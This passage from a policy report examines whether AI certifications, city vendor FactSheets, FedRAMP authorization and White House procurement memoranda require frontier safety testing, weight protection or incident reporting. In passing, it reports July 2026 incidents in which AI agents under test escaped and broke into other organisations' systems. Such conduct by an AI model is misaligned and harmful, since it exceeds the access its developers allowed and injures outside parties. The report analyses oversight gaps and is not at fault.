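Companies that sell AI clearly think the certificate is worth having, but it is harder to show that buyers insist on it. CEPA says the certificate gives nervous corporate customers valuable evidence, but does not name a customer that refuses to buy without it. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company, told CEPA that standards had given the firm structure for managing AI risk, data security and privacy, which would be useful even if no customer had asked. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security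 with STAR for AI* claims that AI-specific risk has become part of procurement. The Alliance has an interest in saying so, since the page promotes its own programme.

HITRUST, an organisation that certifies information security, puts more emphasis on testing. Its AI security certification covers evaluations, such as red-teaming, that check whether a system's defences work. A buyer who requires this certificate therefore asks for more than a list of policies, although the certificate is still about security.

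AIUC-1 is a certification for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents, which are systems that can take actions, such as issuing a refund, as well as answer questions. It leaves ordinary company security to SOC 2 and the ISO standards. Bregkou found that the version of AIUC-1 for the second quarter of 2026 fully covered 70 of the Alliance's controls, partly covered 73 and omitted 104. AIUC-1 deliberately leaves 97 of the omitted controls, on matters such as physical security and staffing, to the other standards. Excluding those, it at least partly covers 143 of 150 controls, or about 95%. The other seven omissions include a requirement to test the plan for responding to AI incidents.

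This comparison is a poor guide to frontier safety because Bregkou counted only which of the Alliance's controls also appear in AIUC-1. A test for severe misuse that appeared only in AIUC-1 would not affect the numbers. The certificate may also apply to a company other than the one that trained the model. If a start-up builds a refund agent on OpenAI's API, the start-up is responsible for the agent's AIUC-1 certificate.

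Corporate buyers could require a developer to publish a safety framework instead of asking for certificates. No company appears to have announced such a requirement, or to have announced stricter terms in response to the July 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, in which AI agents under test broke into other organisations' systems. But contracts between companies are usually confidential, so some buyers may have set such terms privately.

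### The questions that cities and states ask

American state and local governments set up the GovAI Coalition in 2023 to share tools for governing AI, and it now has more than 600 public-sector members. Its main form for vendors is the AI FactSheet, a set of 23 open-ended questions. The coalition compares the FactSheet to the nutrition facts on food packaging and tells purchasing staff to require a completed one. Vendors that join the coalition's registry pledge to complete a FactSheet for every AI system they intend to sell to government agencies, and to keep it up to date. Some members have issued the template under their own names. Sacramento County calls its version the *AI Fact Sheet for Third Party Systems*.

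No question in the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* mentions red-teaming, dangerous capabilities or a safety framework. Four come closest:

- The question on test data includes "Under what conditions has the system been tested?"
- The question on robustness is about how the system handles outliers, meaning unusual inputs.
- Another is whether the vendor or an independent party has studied the system's bias, accuracy or unequal effects on different groups, and whether the agency can see the study.
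- The last is a request for links or other information about the vendor's "responsible AI strategy".

A frontier developer could answer the last question with a link to its safety framework, but a vendor could also complete the form by linking to a page of general principles. Most of the other questions concern how well a system works and how it treats residents. An agency needs to know these things before it uses software to identify neglected buildings, for example, but they have little to do with severe misuse.

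The Coalition also offers a contract addendum, the Vendor Agreement, which is stronger because it creates obligations. Johnson and colleagues report that it requires vendors to have a plan for responding to AI incidents, remedy those that occur, and give governments a way to monitor and audit performance. A safety framework may contain similar promises, but the addendum covers the system the city bought, not the developer's own laboratory. Most of the cities Johnson and colleagues interviewed planned to pick the items they cared about most instead of adopting the Coalition's templates whole.

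### What vendors write on the form

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studied 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers used a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, to score how much the answers disclosed on four topics, on a scale from 1 to 3. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, for 60 to 90 minutes each.

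Vendors were best at explaining what their systems were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets got the top score for this. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one FactSheets gave no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure, such as accuracy. Some vendors cited business benefits instead, such as a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time it takes to write a report.

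The vendors that did give numbers often left out what a buyer would need to interpret them. One claimed 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". A chatbot that answers 95% of questions in English correctly but only 60% of those in Vietnamese would score 90% on a test with six English questions for every Vietnamese one. In a neighbourhood where half the questions are in Vietnamese, it would be right about 78% of the time. None of the evaluations in the 39 FactSheets used a public dataset, so a city could not repeat the tests or use them to compare vendors.

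The interviews help explain why the answers were so thin. The Coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, and vendors treated the form partly as an advertisement. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" that saw it. Vendors also worried that competitors would learn their methods from the registry or through public records requests. Both motives lead vendors to describe benefits and leave out technical detail. Some buyers did not mind the missing detail. One city finance specialist said they cared whether the AI solved the problem, not how it worked.

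Other vendors couldn't answer because they had built their products on another company's model and did not know how that company had trained it. They would have the same problem with a question about frontier safety testing. The small vendor in the permit example could only repeat what the large developer had published, and would have little power to demand more. Several interviewees suggested that the form include standard entries for commonly used models, since "everyone is using GPT". If the Coalition did this, it could ask each large developer about safety testing once, instead of asking hundreds of vendors who don't know.

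The scores measure how much vendors disclosed, not whether their answers were true. They also apply more to small vendors than to frontier developers, since none of the vendors interviewed had more than 200 employees. The researchers volunteered in the Coalition's work, which gave them good access but made them less independent of the Coalition. Even so, they recommend that the Coalition not base its quality certification only on FactSheets, and that cities add independent audits, trials or tests of their own.

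They do think the form is useful for starting a conversation. A privacy specialist at one agency recalled a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it knew the agency was not trying to catch it out. If a vendor writes that it handles bias through "a mandatory human review process", the buyer can ask who the reviewers are and what they look for. Asking such questions takes time and knowledge, and agencies short of both often rely on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates as a sign that a vendor is competent. Kuehnert and colleagues point out that no comparable certificates exist for bias or a model's behaviour.

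### Why cities often cannot negotiate or verify

Johnson and colleagues interviewed city employees between December 2023 and June 2024, when cities were only starting to write rules for AI. The researchers found participants through their own contacts, so the cities may have been more interested in the subject than most. Even these cities had trouble getting answers from vendors. Vendors cited intellectual property when they declined to complete FactSheets, and some would not say whether they would train their models on the city's data. Vendors also refused to tell cities whether a system was less accurate for some demographic groups.

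A city's ability to respond depended partly on who had the authority to block a purchase. In one city, official policy required an AI review before purchase. When a vendor told the city's IT director that basic performance information was proprietary, she turned the product down. In other cities, the staff who reviewed AI could not block purchases, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

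Refusing is harder once a city depends on the software. Vendors sometimes added AI features to products cities had bought years before, under contracts with no terms about AI. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Several others struggled to switch off AI features in office software their staff needed.

Cities that did get answers often could not judge them. A privacy manager said her department asked vendors for a system's R-squared value, a measure of how closely its predictions fit the data, but did not know what value would be good enough. The templates cities use leave such thresholds to each city, and most public-sector uses had no standard tests. When the vendor of a gunshot detector would not share evaluations or explain how to assess the system, one city had to invent its own measures. Some employees liked having this control, because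 vendors have little reason to report bad results. Many others thought vendors should do the testing, and participants more broadly wanted a third party to vet AI systems for them. Given how hard it was to check a gunshot detector, few cities could probably check a developer's claims about biological weapons.

Some negotiations went well. One vendor was open about the limits of its autonomous drones, and the city then wrote its policy to keep them out of conditions in which they were inaccurate. This required little of the vendor. Frontier safety testing could be far more expensive for a developer, and a single city is too small a customer to make it worthwhile. As a hypothetical example, if a city pays $50,000 a year for an AI system and the developer earns a 40% margin, the developer can lose at most $20,000 a year in profit by refusing the city's demand. If 600 members of the GovAI Coalition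 each spent that much with the same developer and insisted on the same condition, the developer would have $12 million a year in profit at risk. Cities give up this leverage when each one picks its own terms from the shared template.

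## FedRAMP authorization of AI services

Federal agencies coordinate their requirements more than cities do, at least on cloud security. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), a provider goes through one security assessment, and any agency can reuse the results. A developer that wants civil servants to put government data into its chatbot therefore faces much the same security conditions whichever agency is buying.

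The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how agencies buy and use technology, created FedRAMP in 2011. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many agencies, runs it. Agencies came to treat a FedRAMP authorization as a condition of buying, and FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026) describes the programme as the government's gatekeeper for cloud security. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2022 with the FedRAMP Authorization Act, and OMB called for faster processes in its 2024 memorandum M-24-15.

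In an open letter to his board about this authority, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, wrote that the law and the memorandum explicitly put his office in charge of the processes agencies must follow to assess, authorise and monitor cloud services (FedRAMP, 2025). He added that most agencies had not updated their security policies as the law required, and he blamed FedRAMP for not giving them a clear starting point.

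### How an authorization works

Suppose a developer wants to sell a chatbot to the Department of Agriculture. Under the traditional route, called Rev5, the process has six steps.

1. The developer and the department choose an impact level according to how much harm would follow if someone leaked, altered or blocked the data in the service. The levels are Low (limited harm), Moderate (serious harm) and High (severe or catastrophic harm).
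2. The developer puts in place the controls for that level. They come from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. ExecutiveBiz's *Procurement Sciences Achieves FedRAMP Moderate Authorization* puts the Moderate baseline at more than 325 controls, on matters such as access, encryption and incident response.
3. The developer documents all this in a package of hundreds or thousands of pages and hires an accredited assessor to test it.
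4. An official at the department reads the results, accepts the remaining risk and signs an Authorization to Operate. The department has now "sponsored" the service, and FedRAMP reviews the package.
5. Other agencies can reuse the package, but each decides for itself whether to use the service and for what.
6. The developer keeps reporting on its security for as long as agencies use the service. If a report worries an agency so much that it may stop, the agency must tell FedRAMP.

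FedRAMP changed much of this vocabulary in June 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), Low, Moderate and High became Classes B, C and D, and a new Class A is for providers that plan to reach a higher class later. FedRAMP now calls its own approval a "certification" to avoid confusion with an agency's Authorization to Operate.

### What the 20x route changes

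GSA announced a second route, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025, which lets providers apply directly to FedRAMP without an agency sponsor. Nicole Thompson, FedRAMP's security director, told a conference that sponsorship had been a barrier for many providers because a first authorization was so much work for the agency.

Providers also submit different evidence under 20x, showing how their existing security practices meet a set of Key Security Indicators, with automated checks where possible. For example, a Rev5 provider might write two pages on how its employees log in, while a 20x provider could have software report every day what share of its accounts require a second factor. If a control fails at a random point in the year, the failure goes unnoticed for six months on average when only an annual assessment would catch it, but a daily check finds it within a day. However, automated checks cover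 only what someone has decided to measure. A check for second factors would not show that far too many people have accounts.

FedRAMP tested the 20x route in two pilots. About ten providers took part in the first, at the Low level, and the second, at the Moderate level, ran from November 2025 to March 2026. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that 20x had become generally available in June, with applications for Classes B and C opening on 31 August. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027. Class D has no 20x route yet, but FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* reports that a pilot should begin by March 2027.

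A separate reform affects how quickly new models reach agencies. Under FedRAMP's older process, a provider met the agency's official before making a significant change, then engaged an assessor unless they agreed that the change was routine. FedRAMP's draft replacement proposed letting providers make "adaptive" changes, which are significant but routine, without consulting agencies, while still requiring consultation before "transformative" changes, which alter major functions. The final rules keep these categories, none of which depends on whether a new model is better at helping with cyberattacks than the one it replaces.

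### Priority for AI services

In August 2025 the council of federal chief information officers, the CIO Council, urgently asked FedRAMP to put chatbots for federal workers at the front of the queue. FedRAMP (2025) agreed, and set five criteria. To qualify, a service must:

- Offer features that large organisations need, such as single sign-on (one login for many systems), access based on a person's role, and usage analytics.
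- Keep customers' data separate. Anything a model learns by training on a customer's data must stay in that customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise.
- Show demand from at least five major agencies, or have a specific recommendation from the CIO Council.
- Be available through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts with terms that GSA has already negotiated.
- Be able to meet the requirements for a 20x authorization within two months of acceptance.

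FedRAMP also helped qualifying developers before and after they applied. The government was offering something AI companies wanted, and it could have asked for a published safety framework in return. A developer that already had one could have met this condition with almost no extra effort. The data rule is the only one of the five that concerns training, and it protects the customer's information.

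### OpenAI's path to Moderate

ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list. OpenAI planned to complete a Low authorization by early November 2025, but the government shut down that autumn. By December, three services had met the criteria, and FedRAMP expected to authorize all of them in January. FedRAMP also announced that it would act as the assessor itself for the first time.

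FedRAMP's marketplace, the public list of certified services, lists OpenAI as certified since 9 January 2026, presumably at the Low level. The Moderate pilot was open to prioritised AI services, and on 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API had passed it. The company said its security and engineering staff had implemented the indicators, collected and validated evidence, and gone through several rounds of review. It added that agencies could now use its most powerful models, including GPT-5.5, subject to their own authorization decisions.

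OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes the certified products as separate versions with fewer features than the commercial ones. The FedRAMP web version of ChatGPT, for instance, supports only ordinary chat. API customers must send their requests through a designated government route. OpenAI says it wants to narrow the gap with its commercial products, but it still lists the FedRAMP version of ChatGPT as a separate product.

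### Where the other developers stand

FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* reports that by early November 2026 Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, had become the first company to meet the final requirements for Class C certification, while OpenAI and Google held certifications from the pilots. It also lists Anthropic among the companies with products in the queue, but does not mention xAI.

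| Service | Level | Whose authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Enterprise and API | Class C (Moderate), full 20x | Perplexity |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI API, government versions | Class C (Moderate), 20x pilot | OpenAI |
| Gemini for Government | Class B (Low), 20x pilot | Google |
| Claude for Government | High | Palantir |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | High | Amazon |
| Claude on Google's Vertex AI | High | Google |
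| Claude Enterprise | In process for 20x Moderate | Anthropic |

Claude for Government has a High rating, the highest of the developers' own chatbots, but Anthropic's *Get started with Claude for Government* (2026) says the authorization is held through a federal cloud service run by Palantir, a software company with many government customers. A product that runs in an authorized cloud can inherit some of its host's controls. If Palantir already has an approved way to guard its servers and log who enters the system, Anthropic does not have to build another. A High rating is therefore partly an assessment of the host.

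When agencies use Claude through Bedrock or Vertex AI, Amazon or Google runs the service. Anthropic tells public-sector customers that FedRAMP certifies cloud services, and that its models are "software components, not cloud services". An agency that uses Claude this way has evidence about Amazon's or Google's security, but little about security at Anthropic itself. Perplexity's certification is even further removed from the model developers because, as FedScoop notes, its platform uses language models from other companies. A developer's model can therefore be part of a certified service without the developer seeking certification for it.

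Few agencies seem to have used the 20x certifications to authorize these services formally. In November, the marketplace showed one agency authorization for OpenAI. In September, FedRAMP's *Gemini for Government* page there showed two for Google. FedRAMP says that agencies already use the pilot services widely but that it lacks the data to show this. In May, FedTech reported that most agencies had not reviewed a 20x package and that many weren't sure what to do with one.

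Current prices are too low to explain why developers seek FedRAMP authorization. Anthropic offered Claude for Government to federal agencies for $1 per agency until August 2026, and Perplexity charges 25 cents. Later sales are worth far more. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) announced a 40% discount for federal, state and local governments, with estimated savings of $1 billion. If all the savings come from the discount, governments would pay $1.5 billion for services with a list price of $2.5 billion, over a period that Anthropic does not state.

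### What lies inside the assessment boundary

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) tells providers to include every resource that is likely to handle federal customers' data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The provider identifies these resources and documents its reasoning. Schellman, the firm that assessed Claude for Government, reads the rule to mean that nothing else has to be in the boundary.

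The servers that run a government chatbot are clearly inside the FedRAMP authorization boundary. So are the model weights on those servers, since the model handles everything an official types. It is less clear whether the boundary includes an AI developer's other systems.

Training systems could fall inside or outside the authorization boundary. Stealing weights from a research cluster would not leak or change federal data, so the risk of theft gives no reason to include the cluster. But an intruder who tampered with training might make the model leak what officials later type into it, so an assessor could argue that the training systems are "likely" to affect federal data. A developer would probably reply that such an attack is unlikely and that it checks a model before moving it to the government servers. FedRAMP aims for boundaries narrow enough to avoid unnecessary reviews, which favours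 the developer.

Under the same test, a researcher's access to weights elsewhere in the company is outside the boundary unless the researcher can also change what runs on the government servers. An unreleased model, even a more dangerous one, is outside until the government service uses it. Consumer products are also outside, except for systems they share with the government version, such as a common login system for engineers. FedRAMP usually does not cover software that agencies install on their own computers, so a coding tool on an official's laptop could be outside the boundary while the cloud service it calls is inside.

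Agencies can check what a particular boundary covers. OpenAI, for example, lets them read its assessment scope in its Trust Portal, so they could see whether the scope includes any training systems. A provider may also attach information about resources outside the boundary, clearly marked as uncertified. A developer could attach its safety framework, and agencies could ask to see it, but FedRAMP would not assess whether the developer followed it.

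### FedRAMP and the five elements

Neither route requires dangerous-capability tests. The assessment covers whether the service protects federal data, so a service could pass even if its model gave users expert help with a nerve agent.

FedRAMP's impact levels depend on the sensitivity of an agency's data, unlike the thresholds in a safety framework, which depend on a model's capabilities. Gemini for Government is rated Low and Claude for Government High, but these ratings are not evidence of which company's model is more dangerous. FedRAMP does not require a developer to stop or delay a release because of what a model can do.

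FedRAMP does more than SOC 2 to protect model weights. Under Rev5, it prescribes controls, whereas a company that commissions a SOC 2 report chooses its own. A High authorization is probably the strongest evidence discussed so far that the copies on government servers are protected, but it does not cover copies elsewhere. FedRAMP also restricts what the developer's staff can do inside the government environment, but not how the developer uses its models internally.

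An independent assessor normally reviews the service, but only for security. Providers must also report incidents. FedRAMP used to give them one hour to report any incident, but in April 2026 it proposed deadlines that vary with the class of service and the severity of the incident, according to Mondaq. A developer would probably not have to tell FedRAMP if its AI agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, but did not affect the government service or federal data.

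### Does a faster route ask for less?

The 20x route lets providers rely on their existing practices, which brings it closer to SOC 2. When GSA announced the priority for AI, its deputy administrator said 20x was for companies that already used modern cloud infrastructure and followed industry best practice. Authorization may require such a company to collect new evidence without making it much more secure.

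The pilots give more specific reasons for concern. GSA called getting services authorised "in record time" FedRAMP's number one priority, and FedRAMP then took on the assessor's job for the prioritised AI services. This meant that an office under pressure to approve services quickly was also checking the evidence for them, although, unlike a private assessor, it was not paid by the developer. The pilots were also less demanding than the final rules, which add assurance requirements for Classes B and C, according to MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification*. OpenAI and Google earned their certifications under the pilot terms.

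FedRAMP argues that faster authorization does not mean weaker security. It considers measured outcomes better evidence of security than a paragraph describing a provider's capabilities, and a continuous feed better than an annual snapshot. It tells assessors in its guidance to examine every applicable rule and plainly report any disagreements with the provider. For changes to certified services, FedRAMP (2026) says that notification "still requires strict change management". It also disputes how fast the reform has been, since the first certification under the final rules came 17 months after GSA announced 20x.

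Much of this reply is convincing. A thousand-page package does not stop an intruder, and waiting for a sponsor does not make a provider more secure. The older route was also getting quicker before 20x had much effect. FedScoop reported 114 authorizations in fiscal 2025 by July, against 49 in all of fiscal 2024, and only four services had been authorized through 20x. The reply is weaker on the AI pilots, where FedRAMP relaxed the requirements and replaced the independent assessor at the same time. The change of route makes little difference to frontier safety, because Rev5 did not require the tests or thresholds either.

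A cheaper route could spread FedRAMP's security practices further. The hypothetical developer met a hosting rule in a separate environment because this cost $30 million, compared with $50 million company-wide. If 20x cut the company-wide cost to $20 million, the developer would certify its commercial service instead, and its business customers would get the same protection. OpenAI, however, used 20x and still made separate versions. Anthropic may provide a better test. In October 2026 it was seeking a 20x Moderate certification for Claude Enterprise, which runs on its commercial infrastructure. If Anthropic certifies that infrastructure without splitting off a government version, companies that buy Claude Enterprise will benefit from a condition that only federal agencies imposed.

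## White House guidance on buying software and AI

FedRAMP covers the cloud service that holds an agency's data. Agencies follow OMB memoranda on how suppliers write software and train models. The memoranda bind agencies, not companies, so their terms apply to a developer only when an agency writes them into a solicitation or contract. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law-review article, calls such documents "intermediate instruments" because officials use them to turn broad principles into procedures.

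OMB recently stopped requiring agencies to ask how a company secures its software development. It now requires them to ask for evidence that a language model is truthful and politically neutral.

### The secure software attestation

In 2020 attackers broke into SolarWinds, whose network-management software many federal agencies used, and hid malicious code in an official update. The update carried the company's genuine digital signature, so customers had little reason to suspect it. The weakness was in the computers SolarWinds used to build its software, which customers could not see. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* traces the government's later attestation form to this attack and several smaller ones.

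OMB created the requirement in September 2022 with memorandum M-22-18. As Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) explains, agencies had to obtain attestations about secure development from software producers before deploying their products. CISA published a standard form in March 2024. The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, signed it to confirm four practices:

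- The company builds its software in secure environments, for example by separating build systems, logging access and requiring a second factor at login.
- It makes a good-faith effort to keep its sources of code trustworthy.
- It records where its own code and third-party components came from.
- It checks for vulnerabilities before each release and gives outsiders a way to report them.

A producer that could not confirm that it followed a practice could offer the agency a plan for closing the gap. It could also submit an assessment by a FedRAMP-accredited assessor instead of its own statement.

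OMB softened the requirement in June 2023 with M-23-16, which postponed the deadlines and exempted third-party components and free, publicly available proprietary software. The exemption for free software would probably have covered an official's use of a free chatbot.

M-22-18 counted cloud services as software, so it applied to developers that sold agencies a chatbot or an API. But the form was about code, so a developer could sign it truthfully without saying who could copy its model weights or whether anyone had tampered with its training data.

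NIST addressed these questions in July 2024 with SP 800-218A, a version of its secure development practices for generative AI and "dual-use foundation models", highly capable general models that could seriously threaten security or public safety. NIST recommends that developers protect weights from unauthorised access, check training data for poisoning, and consider red-teaming among other tests. OMB never added these practices to the compulsory software form, so they were voluntary for the about 18 months that agencies had both documents. If OMB had added them, protecting model weights during development would have become a condition of selling to almost any agency. A developer that trains one model for all its customers could not easily have limited that protection to the federal ones.

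### What agencies may still ask for

OMB withdrew both memoranda on 23 January 2026 with M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). In it, OMB director Vought called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security and neglected insecure hardware.

Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and write their own policies for checking it. They may also choose to:

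- Keep using the attestation form.
- Require a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product, on request. For a cloud service, the list should cover the environment that is actually running.
- Refer to NIST's secure development practices and their "associated appendices", which could be taken to include SP 800-218A.

An agency can therefore still ask an AI developer to attest that it protects its model weights, but is not required to. A software bill of materials would be less useful for this purpose because it lists software components, not who has access to a model.

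Like the questionnaires that banks send to suppliers, the old form usually went unchecked. It had also created some uncertainty for contractors, according to *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026). But Vought offers no data showing that signing it displaced better security work. The clearest drawback of withdrawing the form is that a producer that refuses to sign now risks only its sales to agencies that still ask for it, rather than its sales across the government.

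### Three memoranda on buying AI

OMB addressed AI separately in M-24-10, issued in March 2024. It encouraged agencies buying generative AI, and dual-use foundation models in particular, to require adequate testing and safeguards and to obtain test results, including those from red-teaming, on risks such as discriminatory, deceptive or unsafe outputs. Agencies could have read "unsafe" to include instructions for making a weapon, but OMB did not require them to.

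M-24-18, issued that September, added detailed purchasing rules. For AI that could affect people's rights or safety, agencies had to obtain enough documentation to manage the risks, and the memorandum provided for vendors to report serious incidents. The rules applied to solicitations from late March 2025, but OMB replaced them on 3 April. Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) explains that President Trump had ordered OMB to revise M-24-18 to fit a policy of American "global AI dominance".

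The replacement, M-25-22, mostly protects the government as a customer. Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* lists directives on intellectual property, performance monitoring and avoiding dependence on one vendor. Vendors need an agency's explicit permission before they train commercial models on its non-public data. OMB kept extra safeguards for "high-impact" uses, such as deciding who receives a benefit, but dropped the passage on dual-use foundation models.

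M-26-04, issued on 11 December 2025, implements Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for large language models. Under "truth-seeking", a model should be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers should not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

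*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) divides the information agencies should seek into a minimum and an enhanced level. In every solicitation for a language model, agencies must request an acceptable use policy, resources for users, a way to report outputs that violate the principles, and a model, system or data card. A card typically summarises how the developer trained the model, what risks it found, what it did about them, and how the model scored on tests.

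For riskier uses, an agency may also ask about:

- Training steps that affect accuracy, and any training outside the United States.
- System prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) and the types of output that safety filters block.
- Red-teaming for bias, the results of bias tests, and scores for accuracy and honesty.
- Changes the developer made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government.
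- Changes made by a vendor that resells another company's model.

The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that OMB was directing vendors to measure and disclose political bias. Under the memorandum, however, vendors have to disclose such measurements only if an agency asks for the enhanced information.

| | M-24-18, with M-24-10 | M-25-22 | M-26-04 |
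|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Documentation for uses affecting rights or safety | Limits on training with government data | Summary in a card, more on request |
| Evaluation and red-teaming | Encouraged for generative AI, including tests for unsafe outputs | Performance tests, mainly for high-impact uses | Test scores in a card. Bias tests and red-teaming for bias on request |
| Safeguards | Encouraged for generative AI | Required for high-impact uses | Known risks and mitigations in a card, details of safety filters on request |
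| Mandatory terms | Risk management for uses affecting rights or safety | Data rights, protection against lock-in, support for high-impact safeguards | The four basic items and compliance with the two principles |
| Main exemptions | National security systems, common products with minor AI features, contractors' incidental use | The same | National security systems, models under free open-source licences, contractors' incidental use |
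| Status | Replaced in April 2025 | In force | In force until 11 December 2027, unless OMB decides otherwise |

All three memoranda exempt national security systems, which include many intelligence and weapons systems. OMB encourages agencies to apply M-26-04 to these systems where practicable but does not require it, even of the agencies that use AI for the most dangerous work.

### From memorandum to contract at the Energy Department

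OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), an acquisition letter of 8 May, shows how a memorandum becomes a contractual duty.

1. The office that wants the chatbot assesses its likely effects on matters such as privacy, cybersecurity and bias. If the use is high-impact, the department's chief AI officer must agree in writing, and legal and security staff must also review it.
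2. The contracting officer writes a solicitation with accuracy thresholds, a demand for a bias testing plan, and criteria for scoring each bidder's ability to reduce risk.
3. The contracting officer adds a clause called "Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles" to the solicitation and the contract.
4. The winning contractor keeps its documentation current and checks at least once a year that the chatbot still complies. It also gives advance notice of changes to the model or its safety policies that are likely to affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of outputs the government uses.
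5. If the department finds a material breach, it sends a written notice. A contractor that does not fix the problem in time may lose payment, have functions suspended, receive a bad performance record or lose the contract.

The clause lets officials request more safety information than OMB suggested. OMB's memorandum mentions red-teaming only as a check for bias, whereas the department can request information on all "pre-deployment red-teaming and adversarial testing performed". A contracting officer could ask, for example, whether the developer had tested a model for help with nuclear weapons, a subject the department knows unusually well. The contractor would have to describe any such tests, but the clause does not require it to run them.

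If a consulting firm wins the contract and hires a smaller company to build the chatbot, both must accept the clause, because it applies to subcontractors at every tier. The developer of the underlying model may not have to, because an ordinary API subscription may not count as a subcontract. Vought acknowledges that what an agency can learn through an intermediary depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate. A developer has more reason to cooperate with a large reseller than with a start-up that spends a few thousand dollars a month.

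The letter leaves out much of the department's most sensitive work. It does not cover national security systems or, for now, the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons. The department explains that the policy is hard to apply to research.

### False Claims Act exposure

In the Energy Department's clause, the parties agree that compliance is a "material" requirement and a condition of payment. This wording makes it easier for the government to use the False Claims Act against a contractor that lies. A company is liable under the Act if it knowingly submits a false claim for payment or causes someone else to submit one, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee who knows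 about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money, which makes lying riskier than in most private contracts.

Suppose a contractor bills the department $2 million for the grants chatbot and reports that it has completed the annual checks, although nobody ran them. If a court treated the whole payment as the government's loss, the contractor would owe $6 million plus penalties. A developer could also be liable, even without a government contract of its own, if it knowingly supplied false test results that caused the false claim.

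In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that calling a requirement material is relevant but not decisive. If the department kept paying while knowing that the contractor had skipped the checks, the contractor could argue that the checks had not mattered to the decision to pay.

Liability also depends on how definite the contractor's statement was. The Act works best for specific statements about process, such as "We ran these 500 pairs of prompts in March," which is either true or false. "The model is ideologically neutral" is partly a judgment, so if a company sincerely believed it, proving that the company lied would be difficult. The Act would also suit a developer's statement that it ran a particular dangerous-capability test before releasing a model, but M-26-04 does not direct agencies to obtain such a statement.

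### The Defense Department's guidance

The Defense Department issued its guidance on 20 October 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported that John Tenaglia, who oversees the department's contracting policy, told staff that compliance with the White House directives was mandatory. But he let each part of the department adapt the language to the context and risk of its purchases. The guidance includes three templates: a memorandum for choosing what information to request, text for solicitations, and text for contracts.

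MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes how the Defense Department would handle a disputed output. If an analyst received a slanted summary of a foreign election, for example, the department could send the contractor a written notice requiring a response within 15 business days. The requirements are meant to be material, so the department would have grounds to act if the contractor refused to correct a violation. This procedure could catch bias that users notice, but it is poorly suited to detecting dangerous capabilities, which ordinary use rarely reveals.

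Contracting staff can also ask about training, evaluations and safeguards, depending on the risk. Lyskawa (2026) reported that officials could apply the guidance's broad language unevenly, which could deter smaller contractors. Like many of the vendors that complete FactSheets for cities, those contractors may not be able to answer the staff's questions.

### The memoranda and the five elements

Applied to the five elements of a safety framework, the guidance covers little, although the software attestation came closest on access to development systems.

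| Element | Software attestation | M-24-18, with M-24-10 | M-25-22 | M-26-04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | None | Encouraged only in general terms, as tests for unsafe outputs | None | None required, though a card may report them |
| Thresholds that trigger action | Only for software vulnerabilities | None for dangerous capabilities | None for dangerous capabilities | None |
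| Protection of model weights | Indirect, through secure build systems | No specific requirement | No specific requirement | None. Agencies should avoid asking vendors to disclose weights |
| Controls on internal use | Access to build systems only | None | None | None |
| Outside review or incident reporting | Outside assessment optional | Incidents involving systems that agencies bought | Monitoring of systems that agencies bought | User reports of outputs that violate the principles |

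The cards are the most likely way for frontier safety information to reach an agency under M-26-04. Frontier developers often publish system cards that report tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and sending one would satisfy the request for a card. A developer that had run no such tests could also satisfy it with a card that covered accuracy and bias.

### Could M-26-04 become a model for safety requirements?

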